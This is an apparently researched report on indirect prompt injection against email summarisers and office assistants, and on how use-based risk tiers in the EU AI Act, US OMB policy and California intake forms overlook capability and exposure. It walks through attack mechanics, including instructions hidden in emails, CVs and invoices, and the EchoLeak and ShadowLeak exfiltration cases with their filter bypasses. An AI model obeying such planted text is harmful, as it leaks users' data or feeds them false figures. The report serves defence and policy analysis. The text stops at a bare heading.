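# How AI Tools Rated Low-Risk Become Attack Vectors When They Read Untrusted Content

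## AI assistants that read outside text, and why they can be misdirected

An AI assistant is software that passes text to a large language model and shows a person the result. A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time. Many everyday assistants work on text their users did not write, for example when they summarise incoming email, score job applications or answer questions from web pages. Much of that material is untrusted content, meaning any text, image or file that someone other than the user or the tool's operator could have written or altered.

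An email summariser is about the simplest case. *An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run* describes one that Gibney set up in an isolated laboratory at the security company Forcepoint. An Outlook add-in reads the open message, and a script joins its headers and body into a single prompt, the block of text that goes to the model. The script sends this prompt with a brief instruction from the developer to summarise the email, and the add-in displays the model's response. The tool cannot send mail, search the mailbox or open a link. However, a stranger can write the email it summarises, and the user may well read the summary instead of the email.

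### One sequence of tokens

The model receives the developer's instruction, the user's request (if the user typed one) and the stranger's email as one sequence of tokens, the words and word fragments into which software cuts text before a model processes it. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes a model's entire input as one continuous stream of system instructions, user queries, earlier dialogue, retrieved documents and the model's own reasoning.

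Developers of current models use role tags, special markers that label a stretch of text as the developer's, the user's, the model's own, or the output of a tool such as a web search. The tags also set priority, so a developer's instructions outrank a user's, and the model is supposed to use text from a tool as information, never as instructions. If models always kept to the tags, a summariser that read an instruction in a stranger's email would report it rather than follow it.

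Models do not reliably follow the tags that mark who is speaking. Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on the internal activity of several models, using identical passages under different tags so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tag. When run on other text, the classifiers showed that the models identified the speaker largely from a passage's style, and that style outweighed the tag when the two conflicted.

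*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) traces the weakness to an earlier stage of processing. In a standard model, each token has one embedding, the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The word "send" has the same embedding whether a developer or a spammer wrote it. Because the embedding doesn't show whether a token is part of an instruction to follow or data to process, the model has to infer this from context, which it learns to do in training but does imperfectly.

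### Direct and indirect prompt injection

On 11 September 2022, Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the passage to be translated contained a competing instruction. The next day, the software developer Simon Willison named the problem "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022). He was worried about products, because companies were already building software on GPT-3 by joining their own instructions to whatever text came in.

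In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the hostile instruction into the system. People did this within days to a recruitment startup's Twitter bot and got it to post absurd replies. The embarrassment falls mostly on the operator.

In an indirect prompt injection, someone with no direct access to an AI system places instructions in content that the system later reads and treats as commands. Greshake, Endres and colleagues introduced the term in February 2023 in *Not what you've signed up for*, which gave the first systematic account of the problem. They pointed out that researchers had until then assumed the attacker and the user were the same person. When an assistant retrieves web pages or reads email, an outsider can leave instructions on a page for it to fetch, or email them to the victim, even if the user types nothing wrong. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, likewise says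 in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems that a third party mounts the attack and that the user is in many cases the victim.

Greshake and colleagues built mock assistants on GPT-4 that could search, read and send email, consult an address book and keep notes. They also tested Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, on pages stored on their own machines so that no real user would see the planted text. Instructions in the retrieved text steered both the mock assistants and Bing Chat. The researchers sorted the consequences into theft of information, fraud, malware, intrusion, manipulated content and loss of service.

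Greshake and colleagues showed that planted instructions could misdirect an AI product that the public was already using, and they reported that their first draft of the instructions often worked. However, they did not measure success rates, and they had no access to the office assistants that Microsoft was then rolling out. The instructions they planted for GitHub Copilot, which suggests code to programmers, lost much of their effect inside larger programs.

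### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison's first idea for a remedy came from databases, which programs query in a language called SQL. If a website pastes a visitor's username straight into a query, a visitor can type SQL into the username box and change what the query does, perhaps copying or deleting a whole table. Parameterised queries prevent this by having the program send the database a fixed query with a placeholder, and send the username separately. The database engine treats the username as a value, so no combination of characters can turn it into a command.

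Willison wanted the same for language models, with one slot for instructions and another for data. A reader soon pointed out that one GPT-3 model already had two such slots, and it was vulnerable to injection through the second. Four days after the first post, Willison (2022) admitted in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* to knowing how to beat SQL injection but having no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. By April 2023, Willison thought the two-slot fix would be "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the existing architecture.

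The fullest statement of why comes from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the arm of the intelligence agency GCHQ that advises on computer security. On 8 December 2025 its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, warned security professionals that the familiar comparison was misleading them. (The agency does not publish most surnames.)

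David C argues that a language model, unlike a database, has no built-in separation between instructions and data. A database engine carries out SQL instructions and stores or uses data along the way, so a parameterised query only has to enforce a difference that already exists. A language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far. In David C's example, a recruiter's tool asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve them. The model processes both that line and the recruiter's instruction as earlier tokens that make some continuations more likely than others. Developers can train a model to favour instructions over data, or mark the data as data, but they are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks. David C concludes that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as parameterised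 queries fixed SQL injection.

The history of SQL injection is a warning. Attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases but few were protected. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* names Sony Pictures, LinkedIn and the Indian government among the organisations that lost data. Developers had a complete fix available, but took about a decade to adopt it widely, and breaches continued in the meantime.

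### The confused deputy

David C would rather have engineers think of prompt injection as a case of the confused deputy, a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 essay *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a system directory, so Tymshare's staff had given it permission to write to that directory. The company's billing records were in the same place. One customer learned the name of the billing file and told the compiler to send the debugging output there. The operating system checked that the compiler had permission to write to the file and let it overwrite the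 bills.

The customer could not have written to the billing file alone. Hardy argues that the compiler had authority from both the customer and the company but could not indicate which it was using for a given write. Tymshare's engineers first added a command to switch between the two authorities, but this grew complicated as programs turned out to need more than two. The better solution was for the customer to pass the compiler a reference instead of a file name. The reference both identifies a file and carries the customer's permission to write to it. The compiler uses that reference for the debugging output and a separate one for the statistics. A customer without permission to write to the billing file cannot supply such a reference for it.

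An email assistant is in much the same position as the compiler, because it has its user's access and reads text from people who have none. Hardy's remedy depends on separate parts of the compiler's code writing statistics and debugging output, so that a programmer can give each part the right permission. But a language model composes every request from the whole sequence of tokens, and no separate part of it handles an outsider's instructions. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to limit what the surrounding system lets them do.

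### How far the argument reaches

David C reasons from how the models work, without an experiment, and hedges the post's central claim by saying that prompt injection "may never" be totally mitigated. Zverev and colleagues give some grounds for the hedge. Their method, ASIDE, applies a fixed rotation to the embedding of every data token, so that "send" in an email and "send" in an instruction differ from the first layer of the network onward. The surrounding software has to know which text is data and which is instructions, as it does in an email client. They tested ASIDE on six fairly small open models and measured the attack success rate, the share of test attempts in which the system followed the planted instruction. The average fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45% to 36% on another.

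The missing boundary is a feature of the usual design, and engineers can build part of one. A partial boundary lowers the success rate of attacks, whereas a parameterised query gives a guarantee. At a rate of 4.9%, roughly one attempt in twenty succeeds, and an attacker can send twenty emails for almost nothing.

Even with better labelling, whether a sentence in outside text is a legitimate instruction can depend on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document containing a sentence that asks the reader to send the completed report to a certain address. That sentence is content if the user asked for a summary, but a legitimate command if the user asked the assistant to carry out the document's instructions. A website never has a good reason to execute a username, but people sometimes want their assistants to do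 what an email asks. A rule that outside text must never count as an instruction would make assistants useless for that.

Developers have not promised a fix either. Writing about defences for its Atlas browser, OpenAI calls prompt injection a long-term challenge and compares it to online scams that target people. The NCSC has also kept its position, and in August 2026 it issued interim advice against relying solely on a model's built-in safeguards, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*.

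### What a misdirected assistant can do

A misdirected assistant can leak private data. NIST gives the example of a model in an email client that forwards some of its user's messages to an inbox the attacker controls. Security specialists call this exfiltration, and it requires the tool to have both access to private data and a way to send it out.

The tool can also take an action its user never asked for. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a summary of an unpaid invoice, and an instruction planted in the invoice makes the assistant pay it. In one of Greshake and colleagues' demonstrations, a mock email client sent the planted text to the contacts in its user's address book. Each attack works only if the assistant has been given the ability to make payments or send email.

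An assistant needs no such power to give a false answer. Chang and colleagues describe the same invoice with a different instruction, which tells the assistant to report the total as $50 instead of the $500 shown. The user asked for a summary and gets one. The software takes only the steps it should, so checking its actions reveals nothing wrong.

This happened even with Gibney's summariser, which cannot take actions. Gibney sent it two emails that looked virtually identical to the recipient, but one also carried text that only the model received. The tool summarised each email ten times. All ten summaries of the clean email gave the correct deadline of 21 August 2026. All ten summaries of the altered email gave a false date in September and a sum of 46,200 euros, more than five times the real amount, and none mentioned that the email contradicted itself.

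Gibney's ten-out-of-ten result doesn't show how often a commercial summariser would fail. The test used one message and one model, with the model's randomness set to zero, so the repeat runs add little to the first. The pipeline also had none of the usual protections, and Forcepoint sells security products. The test does show that removing a tool's ability to act doesn't prevent this harm, because the person who reads the summary can still pay the bill. Greshake and colleagues raised the same concern in 2023 about assistants that support medical, financial or legal decisions.

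NIST classifies these attacks differently, grouping false answers and hijacked actions as integrity violations, treating leaks as a privacy matter, and adding attacks that stop a system from working. Separating false answers from unwanted actions is more useful for judging how dangerous a particular tool is, because an operator can prevent many unwanted actions by withholding access but cannot prevent false answers that way.

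### Capability and exposure

A tool's risk therefore depends heavily on its capability and its exposure, neither of which is clear from its job description. Capability is what the tool can technically read, change or send, whatever its stated purpose. Exposure is how easily an outsider can put text in front of it. OpenAI uses a similar pair in its security analysis, in which an attacker needs a "source" (a way to influence the system) and a "sink" (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context).

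Gibney's summariser has very little capability but a lot of exposure, since anyone who knows the address can write to it. Its capability would grow if its owner added a connector, a link that lets an assistant read from or act in another service, so that it could search the whole mailbox and the calendar. If the owner also let it send replies, it would become an AI agent, a system that can call tools and take steps on a user's behalf. The owner might still call it an email summariser. An assistant that answers questions from a manual only its operator can edit has hardly any exposure, even if people use it for more important work.

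Laws such as the EU AI Act, and many company policies, assign an AI tool to a risk tier largely by its purpose, a method known as use-based rating. Is this method inaccurate for tools that do simple jobs but read strangers' text while holding their users' access, and would rating tools by capability and exposure be more accurate?

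## How laws and company policies rate AI tools by their use

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force on 1 August 2024, is the best-known example of rating AI systems by their use. Its tiers reflect how much a system's use could harm health, safety or fundamental rights. Article 5 bans a few practices, such as harmful manipulation. High-risk systems are legal but carry heavy duties, including risk management, logging, human oversight and cybersecurity. Below them, Article 50 sets transparency duties for systems that interact with people or generate content. Other systems have almost no duties under the Act.

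### Two routes to "high-risk"

Article 6 provides two ways for a system to count as high-risk. Under the first, a system qualifies if it is a product under the safety laws listed in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and those laws require an outside body to assess the product before sale. This includes AI in medical devices, machinery and aircraft.

In July 2026 EU lawmakers made the product route depend more on a system's purpose. According to the recitals of *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, a system has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. (The provider is the organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name.) A system meant only for user assistance, convenience or automation has no safety function,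 even if it runs inside a regulated product.

The other route is a list of uses in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Neither route depends on who can write the text a system reads or which accounts the system can access.

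### One design in two tiers

Under the AI Act, the risk tier of a language model that can call tools depends on the job it does. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sorts common business agents into nine categories and identifies which laws apply to each. An agent that screens CVs falls under the employment heading of Annex III, so it is high-risk whatever its provider calls it. The provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a formal check against the Act's requirements, and meet every high-risk duty. If an agent of the same design summarises meeting notes, only the duties in Article 50 apply to it.

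The duties in Article 50 concern transparency. Providers must make sure people know they are interacting with AI, and must mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. Other paragraphs cover deepfakes and systems that infer emotions. A provider could comply fully with Article 50 and still sell a summariser that follows instructions from anyone who emails its user.

Nannini and colleagues' "personal assistant" category is the closest to the email tools in this report. Such an agent drafts replies, archives mail, schedules meetings and books travel, and may have access to a mailbox, a calendar, documents and workplace chat. They list Article 50 as the only AI Act provision it triggers. Their recruitment agent also drafts emails, and it can reach a calendar and an HR database. The two agents have similar capabilities and exposure, since strangers write the CVs and emails they read.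 They are in different tiers because a bad ranking by the recruitment agent can keep an applicant from getting a job.

A general office assistant is harder to rate because its use can change from one request to the next. A company that starts using one to rank job candidates has given it a high-risk purpose and can take on the provider's obligations under Article 25, even though the assistant's access to the mailbox hasn't changed. Nannini and colleagues advise providers of general-purpose agent platforms either to exclude such uses through contracts and technical limits or to design for the most demanding tier they can foresee.

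### Where the cybersecurity duties apply

Article 15 is the part of the EU AI Act most relevant to prompt injection. It requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. An instruction hidden in a CV is such an attempt, so the provider of a CV screener must protect the system against it. Article 15 does not place this duty on the provider of a meeting summariser.

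European standards bodies are writing a technical standard, prEN 18282, to turn this duty into specific requirements. Once the EU cites such a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it is legally presumed to comply. The draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), defines indirect prompt injection in nearly the same way as this report. It covers high-risk systems, but providers of other systems can choose to apply it. A catalogue entry from the German standards body, DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), gives 15 July 2026 as the end of public comment.

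The May 2026 draft covers older attacks in more detail than threats to generative models, which share a single clause of about a page. For example, it has separate clauses on preventing, detecting, responding to, resolving and controlling data poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a model's training data.

According to Nannini and colleagues, who worked from drafts dated January 2026, the drafters illustrate excessive rights with an email agent that needs permission to read mail but not to send or delete it. The example may have changed before the public saw the text. If it remains, the drafters are using a tool that is usually not high-risk to illustrate a duty for high-risk systems.

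Nannini and colleagues argue that telling a model not to delete files is not a security control, because the model may ignore the instruction after a prompt injection. The software around the model has to withhold the delete function. This is least privilege, which means giving a component only the access its task requires. An email assistant needs it whether its user works in sales or recruitment, but Article 15 requires it at most for recruitment.

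### The current dates, and the Commission's view of agents

Even high-risk systems don't have to meet Article 15's cybersecurity requirements yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed the high-risk duties, partly because the technical standards were late and national authorities were not ready. The duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The change took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. Article 50's transparency duties have applied since 2 August 2026, so in December 2026 a CV screener's provider must already meet them but has another year before the cybersecurity duties begin.

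The EU AI Act has no separate category for AI agents. The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* explains that the existing definitions of AI systems and general-purpose models are broad enough to cover them. It calls the Commission's regulatory considerations on agents "only preliminary at this stage" because the technology is changing quickly. The Commission has invited bids for technical help evaluating agents' safety and security.

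The Act does consider capability in one place. The Commission can designate a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk, which gives the model's developer extra duties. The model's autonomy and use of tools can determine whether it is designated. But the designation applies to the model, not the product a company buys. A summariser with no connectors and an agent that can search a mailbox and send replies may run on the same model, and the designation would not distinguish them.

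### The "high-impact" test in the United States

US federal agencies rate AI under a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees how agencies carry out the president's policies. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (M-25-21, 2025) defines AI as high-impact when its output is "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect interests such as civil rights and privacy, access to services like housing and credit, health and safety, critical infrastructure, and strategic assets. Strategic assets include sensitive or classified government information.

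An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, keep people in charge of it, offer appeals and take feedback from the public. If the agency cannot meet these minimum practices and has no waiver, it must stop using the tool. OMB wants the precautions for a tool to be proportionate to "the anticipated risk from its intended use", so in effect it rates tools by their use.

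The test fits an email summariser badly, because in normal operation the summariser's output is rarely the principal basis for anything important. An agent that leaks private messages after reading a hostile email has taken an action that affects privacy, and an official could argue that this makes it high-impact. But to reach that conclusion, the official would have to consider what an outsider could make the tool do, and neither the definition nor OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact depends on that.

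M-25-21 was still the governing policy in late August 2026, when the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's human resources agency, advised other agencies on how to apply it to hiring. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that OPM concluded that AI used to help evaluate applicants is generally not high-impact. OPM reasoned that an official who independently reviews the underlying data and logic supplies the justification for the decision. Use-based ratings therefore depend partly on how a regulator describes the use, and a CV screener that is high-risk in the EU may well escape the extra duties in a US federal agency.

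Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, objected that a tool which summarises and recommends candidates can strongly influence who gets the job. Prompt injection strengthens this objection, because an instruction planted in a CV to inflate the applicant's score may decide who gets an interview if the official mostly reads the tool's summaries. It does little damage if the official reads each CV and forms a separate judgment.

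The OMB memorandum leaves in place the government's separate authorisation process for information systems, under a policy called Circular A-130. An agency therefore has to consider a tool's security whether or not the tool is rated high-impact, though its reviewers may not consider prompt injection.

### What organisations ask before they approve a tool

Staff usually set a tool's risk tier by filling in an intake form before their organisation buys it or switches it on. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment* (2025), a public and unusually detailed example, applies to state bodies and has three levels, Low, Moderate and High. Staff rate the tool's use, the type of data it handles and the damage a security breach would do, and the highest of the three ratings becomes the overall level.

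The AI Council Toolkit's *Risk Tiering* offers private organisations a four-tier template. A tool starts at Tier 1 and moves up a tier for each "yes" to six questions. The document is anonymous and undated, so it shows how someone has designed such a process but not how many companies use it.

| Scheme | What staff must answer | Any question on who can write into the input? | What a low rating means |
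|---|---|---|---|
| OMB | Is the AI's output a principal basis for a decision or action with a significant effect on rights, access to services, safety, infrastructure or strategic assets? | No | No minimum AI practices, but security authorisation still applies |
| California Department of Technology, Part 1 of the full form | Vendor, product, model version, licence and delivery method; the current work process and the AI's part in it; safeguards, disabled features and staff training; types of data; whether the use is mission-critical; the impact of a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | No, though the integrity question covers the damage from unauthorised changes to information | Staff skip Part 2 of the assessment |
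| AI Council Toolkit | Does it affect access to services, benefits or opportunities? Could it cause physical, financial or reputational harm? Is the field regulated? Does it use sensitive personal data? Does it make decisions without human review? Is the use new to the organisation? | No | Self-service templates at Tier 1, a lightweight assessment at Tier 2 |

None of these schemes includes a question about who can write the text the tool will read. The California form and the template do have questions about data as well as purpose, and in California the answer about data can outweigh everything else.

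California gives summarisers, translation tools and spam filters as examples of Low-risk uses. Spam filters are an odd choice if exposure matters, since they read messages from strangers, some of them hostile. But the state rates any tool that processes personal or confidential information as High, and its list of personal information includes names and email addresses. An assistant connected to an employee's real mailbox should therefore be rated High, though a hurried official might rate it Low because "summarization tools" are on the Low list.

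In September 2025 the state added a shorter form for routine office tools that handle only public information. The California Department of Technology's *Generative Artificial Intelligence Risk Assessment for General Office Productivity* (2025) covers tasks such as drafting, summarising, scheduling and help with email. It has no exposure question either, but some of its safeguards reduce exposure. When using a tool for help with email, staff should turn off automatic reading of emails. If a tool can fetch material from the internet as it works, staff must limit it to the state's own ca.gov sites. These safeguards block two of the main ways a stranger's text can reach an assistant. The email safeguard appears beside a ban on pasting confidential threads into prompts, so it may have been meant to protect privacy, but it also helps against injection.

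Other uses on the short form do expose tools to text written by strangers. Staff may use a low-risk tool to summarise public articles, translate websites or summarise customers' survey responses. A tool that handles only public data cannot leak private data, but it can still produce a false summary, as Gibney's isolated email summariser did. The state suggests that staff spot-check survey summaries against the original responses, which would catch some of the false ones. The form also lists scheduling social media posts as a low-risk use, and a misdirected tool that can publish could do damage without any private data.

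The California Department of Technology's *New SIMM 150 GenAI Risk Assessment EZ Forms* explains that an agency that submits the shorter form has met the risk assessment requirements and can go ahead with the purchase. The agency's information security officer must still sign the form, and the Department can audit tools rated Low. Staff who use the full form must submit a new assessment if they later enable AI features that the first one did not cover. This rule is a sensible way to handle a summariser that gradually gains connectors, but it depends on somebody noticing the change.

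Australia's federal policy also considers both use and data. Under the Digital Transformation Agency's *Basic information*, the criteria for covering an AI use include interacting directly with the public without human review, and being designed to use personal, sensitive or classified information. The policy excludes incidental and lower-risk uses. Agencies then rate each risk separately, and the Digital Transformation Agency's *Inherent risk assessment* directs them to use the highest rating as the overall rating.

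The Australian criterion on public interaction comes close to measuring exposure, because it covers tools that strangers can type into, such as public chatbots. But a person who emails an official is not, in any ordinary sense, interacting with the tool that summarises the official's email, and may not know it exists. The policy would probably still cover that summariser under the personal data criterion, but because it could leak data rather than because outsiders can send it text.

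### The criticism, and the case for rating by use

*The EU AI Act is Not Ready for Agents* (Gardhouse and Oueslati, 2026) argues that the Act's treatment of attacks is out of date because lawmakers drafted it before highly capable agents arrived. The attacks it names, such as data poisoning and adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model err), do not fit the case of an agent that reads hidden instructions on a web page. The paper also points out that only model developers must address misuse, while agent providers face general cybersecurity requirements.

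This criticism is somewhat overstated for high-risk systems. Article 15's duty to resist outsiders who try to alter a system's use or outputs is broad enough to cover prompt injection, regardless of the examples listed with it, and the draft standard now defines the attack explicitly. The more serious gap is for tools outside the high-risk tier. Article 15 does not cover an email assistant outside that tier, so a better list of attacks in the article would not help protect it.

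A defender of the tiers can reply that they sort systems by the harm their use can do to people's health, safety and rights, and much of that harm needs no attacker. A CV screener that marks down older applicants is dangerous even if it has no connectors and reads only forms typed in by trusted staff. A rating based on capability and exposure would put it near the bottom. Lawmakers should keep a test that identifies this danger, even if the test misses a vulnerable mail client.

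This view leaves security to other laws, which apply whatever the tier. Nannini and colleagues find that data protection law, the GDPR in the EU, applies to nearly every type of agent, because most handle personal data. The GDPR requires organisations to protect that data with security suited to the risk. The Cyber Resilience Act sets cybersecurity requirements for products with digital elements, a category that includes much ordinary software. A company that connects an assistant to its staff's mailboxes therefore cannot ignore prompt injection just because the AI Act requires only a disclosure. Regulators can also use these laws to address agents directly, as the Spanish data protection authority has done in its guidance.

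The other laws also leave gaps, although the reply is right about the law's structure. The GDPR protects personal data, so it does little for a company whose assistant leaks an unreleased product design or gives a manager a false invoice total. The Cyber Resilience Act mainly binds the makers of products, but the customer often decides which connectors to switch on. Nannini and colleagues report that the group writing the Act's standard for web browsers explicitly excluded browsers with AI agents. The Act may still apply to such a browser, but its maker cannot use that standard to show compliance.

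### When one tier decides the security review

The defence depends on someone else checking security. This happens in US federal agencies, which have a separate authorisation process, and in any company whose security team examines each new tool with its own questions, whatever the AI committee has decided. In these organisations, a low AI tier means only that the tool is unlikely to treat people unfairly or endanger them in normal use, and the rating does not harm security.

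The AI Council Toolkit's template first mentions a security review at Tier 3. Suppose a company that follows the template and has no other process is considering two email assistants. One can only summarise the open message. The other can search the whole mailbox, read the calendar and send replies. Neither affects anyone's access to services, works in a regulated field or makes decisions about people. If the company already uses similar tools and staff count the mailbox as sensitive personal data, each assistant gets one "yes" and is placed in Tier 2. Both get the same lightweight assessment, even though the second could send the contents of the mailbox to a stranger.

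Someone who knows about prompt injection would answer "yes" to the question about financial or reputational harm for the second assistant, which would move it to Tier 3 and trigger a review. Someone who thinks only about the tool's job would answer "no", since drafting replies sounds harmless. Under the template, the person in charge of triage can also adjust a tier. In both cases, the review depends on whether the person answering the question or adjusting the tier already knows about the danger that a security review is supposed to find.

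The template lists code-completion tools in Tier 1, its lowest tier, while California rates code assistants as Moderate. A company that copied the template would let its developers approve these tools with a self-service form and a colleague's confirmation.

Companies have a reasonable motive for using a single tier, because reviewers are scarce and a buyer usually knows what a tool is for but may not know what it can reach. Still, a company can keep its use-based tier for fairness and safety and decide on security review separately, by asking which outside text the tool reads and what it can do with its user's access. Nannini and colleagues, who write about legal compliance, reach a similar conclusion. They say a provider's first task is a full inventory of an agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people, most of which describes what the agent can do. Guidance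 on agents from security agencies in Singapore and the Five Eyes countries starts from much the same facts.

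## Reported exploits in email and office assistants

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers questions about a company's email, files, meetings and chats. It fits Nannini and colleagues' "personal assistant" category, which is usually outside the AI Act's high-risk tier. Since June 2025, security researchers have repeatedly shown that an outsider could make Copilot leak its user's private data, and found a similar flaw in ChatGPT.

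### What a vulnerability disclosure can show

Most of the public evidence comes from vulnerability disclosures. A researcher finds a flaw, reports it privately to the vendor, usually waits for a fix and then publishes an account of what an attacker could have done. The flaw often receives a severity score out of 10 and a number in the CVE list, a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

A disclosure is good evidence that harm was possible in a product people were using. Greshake and colleagues' 2023 tests on mock assistants did not show whether an office product with all its protections switched on would hold up better. A working attack on the product itself settles that question, especially when the vendor confirms the flaw and fixes it.

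The exploits reported in this section are poor evidence of how often such attacks happen. Researchers typically attack accounts they control, and they rarely publish their failed attempts. The companies behind most of the disclosures below also sell protection against attacks like these. Severity scores don't measure frequency either. They reflect how easily someone could exploit a flaw and how much damage could follow, whether or not anyone has tried.

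Security teams have a separate forecast of exploitation, called EPSS. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) gives a 0.4% chance that a Copilot flaw from March 2026 will be exploited in the next 30 days. But that forecast dates from June, and the same record lists an official fix, so the figure doesn't show how likely exploitation was before the flaw was fixed.

Press coverage can blur the difference between a demonstration and a crime. *Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) refers in its headline to a "campaign" that "looks to steal data from victims". The "hackers" were researchers who had reported their findings to Microsoft and knew of no victims.

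### EchoLeak

In January 2025, Aim Security, whose research team is now part of Cato Networks, found that a single email could make Microsoft 365 Copilot send private data to an outsider. Aim named the flaw EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711). *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) gives the team's own account.

The attacker only had to email an employee, from any address, and the employee did not have to open the message. It could sit in the mailbox until the employee asked Copilot about a subject the email mentioned, such as leave of absence, the example given in SecurityWeek's *‘EchoLeak’ AI Attack Enabled Theft of Sensitive Data via Microsoft 365 Copilot*. To answer, Copilot searches the employee's mailbox, files, internal sites and Teams chats for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt. If the search turned up the attacker's email, the model received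 it in the same sequence of tokens as the company's own documents.

Copilot then followed the email's instructions. It picked out the most sensitive information in its context and put it into the web address of an image in its answer. The employee's browser automatically tried to load the image, and the request carried the information to the attacker's server. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reports that the employee would have noticed at most what looked like a broken link or image.

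EchoLeak was a zero-click attack, meaning the victim had to use Copilot but did not have to click anything or make any other mistake. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, describes Copilot scanning email in the background and acting on what it reads. But in Ravia's and SecurityWeek's accounts, nothing happened until the user asked a related question.

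The attack could take anything in the assistant's context, which Ravia defines as the chat history, whatever Copilot had fetched from the company's systems, and preloaded details such as the user's and organisation's names. This was much less than the employee could open, but the attacker didn't need to know where the valuable documents were, because Copilot's search brought some of them into the context and the model chose among them.

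Reddy and Gujral point out that Copilot could not send emails on its own. Displaying a picture was still enough to send data out, though a reviewer listing Copilot's capabilities might well have written that it could read mail and files but send nothing. A rating based on capability therefore has to cover how the software displays an answer, as well as the tools the model can call.

To guard against attacks of this kind, Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a rule limiting which sites a browser could load images from. Aim's email got past all three. Ravia adds that, as far as Aim knew, a customer's administrators had no setting that would have prevented the attack.

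Microsoft scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10, according to *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a record from Spain's cybersecurity institute, INCIBE. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both assessors found that an attacker needed no privileges and no user action, so the gap comes from how they judged the consequences.

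Aim reported EchoLeak to Microsoft soon after finding it. Adir Gruss, Aim's co-founder, told Goldman that Microsoft first tried to fix it in April and found more problems in May. Reddy and Gujral date the full fix to May. Microsoft made the change on its own servers, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim disclosed the flaw on 11 June 2025. Microsoft said it had not affected any customers, and Aim did not know of any victims.

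Secondary accounts sometimes confuse this history. Aim found the flaw. Reddy and Gujral, of George Washington University, wrote an academic case study later in 2025 that relies heavily on Aim's account. Goldman's figure of five months for the fix seems to cover the time until the disclosure in June. Cato's copy of Ravia's article is dated 31 May 2025, more than a week before Aim published anything. According to Reddy and Gujral's own timeline, nobody found any exploitation outside the research, although they also call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized", which sounds like a real theft.

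Ravia proposes the term "LLM scope violation" for cases where an outside email makes a model use internal data without the user's consent. The article compares the model to a privileged program that runs on behalf of an unprivileged one. This is essentially Hardy's confused deputy, though the article doesn't use that name. Willison (2025), in a post also called *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, doubts that the pattern is new or needs its own term. He has seen it in a dozen products with the same combination of access, known as the "lethal trifecta".

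A similar earlier flaw in Copilot supports Willison's point. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes a flaw from February 2024 in which a phishing email made Microsoft 365 Copilot search the user's inbox and hide what it found in a link. The attack depended on the user clicking the link, a step that EchoLeak removed. Microsoft fixed the earlier flaw in July 2024.

### A research agent connected to Gmail

ChatGPT's Deep Research is an agent that gathers material from many sources and writes a report. Users can connect it to Gmail so that it can draw on their email too. To exploit a flaw known as ShadowLeak, researchers sent an email whose hidden text told the agent to find sensitive data in the inbox, put it in a web address, and visit that address.

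With EchoLeak, the victim's browser made the first request, so an employer that monitors its staff's browsers might have seen it. Deep Research made the request from the service's own servers. *Compositional Threat Analysis* points out that the user's browser and the employer's security software might therefore have no record of the theft.

The researchers reported success in 100% of repeated controlled tests. As with Gibney's summariser, that figure comes from one message in one set-up, so it doesn't measure how often hostile emails succeed in general.

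### Links that ask the question for the user

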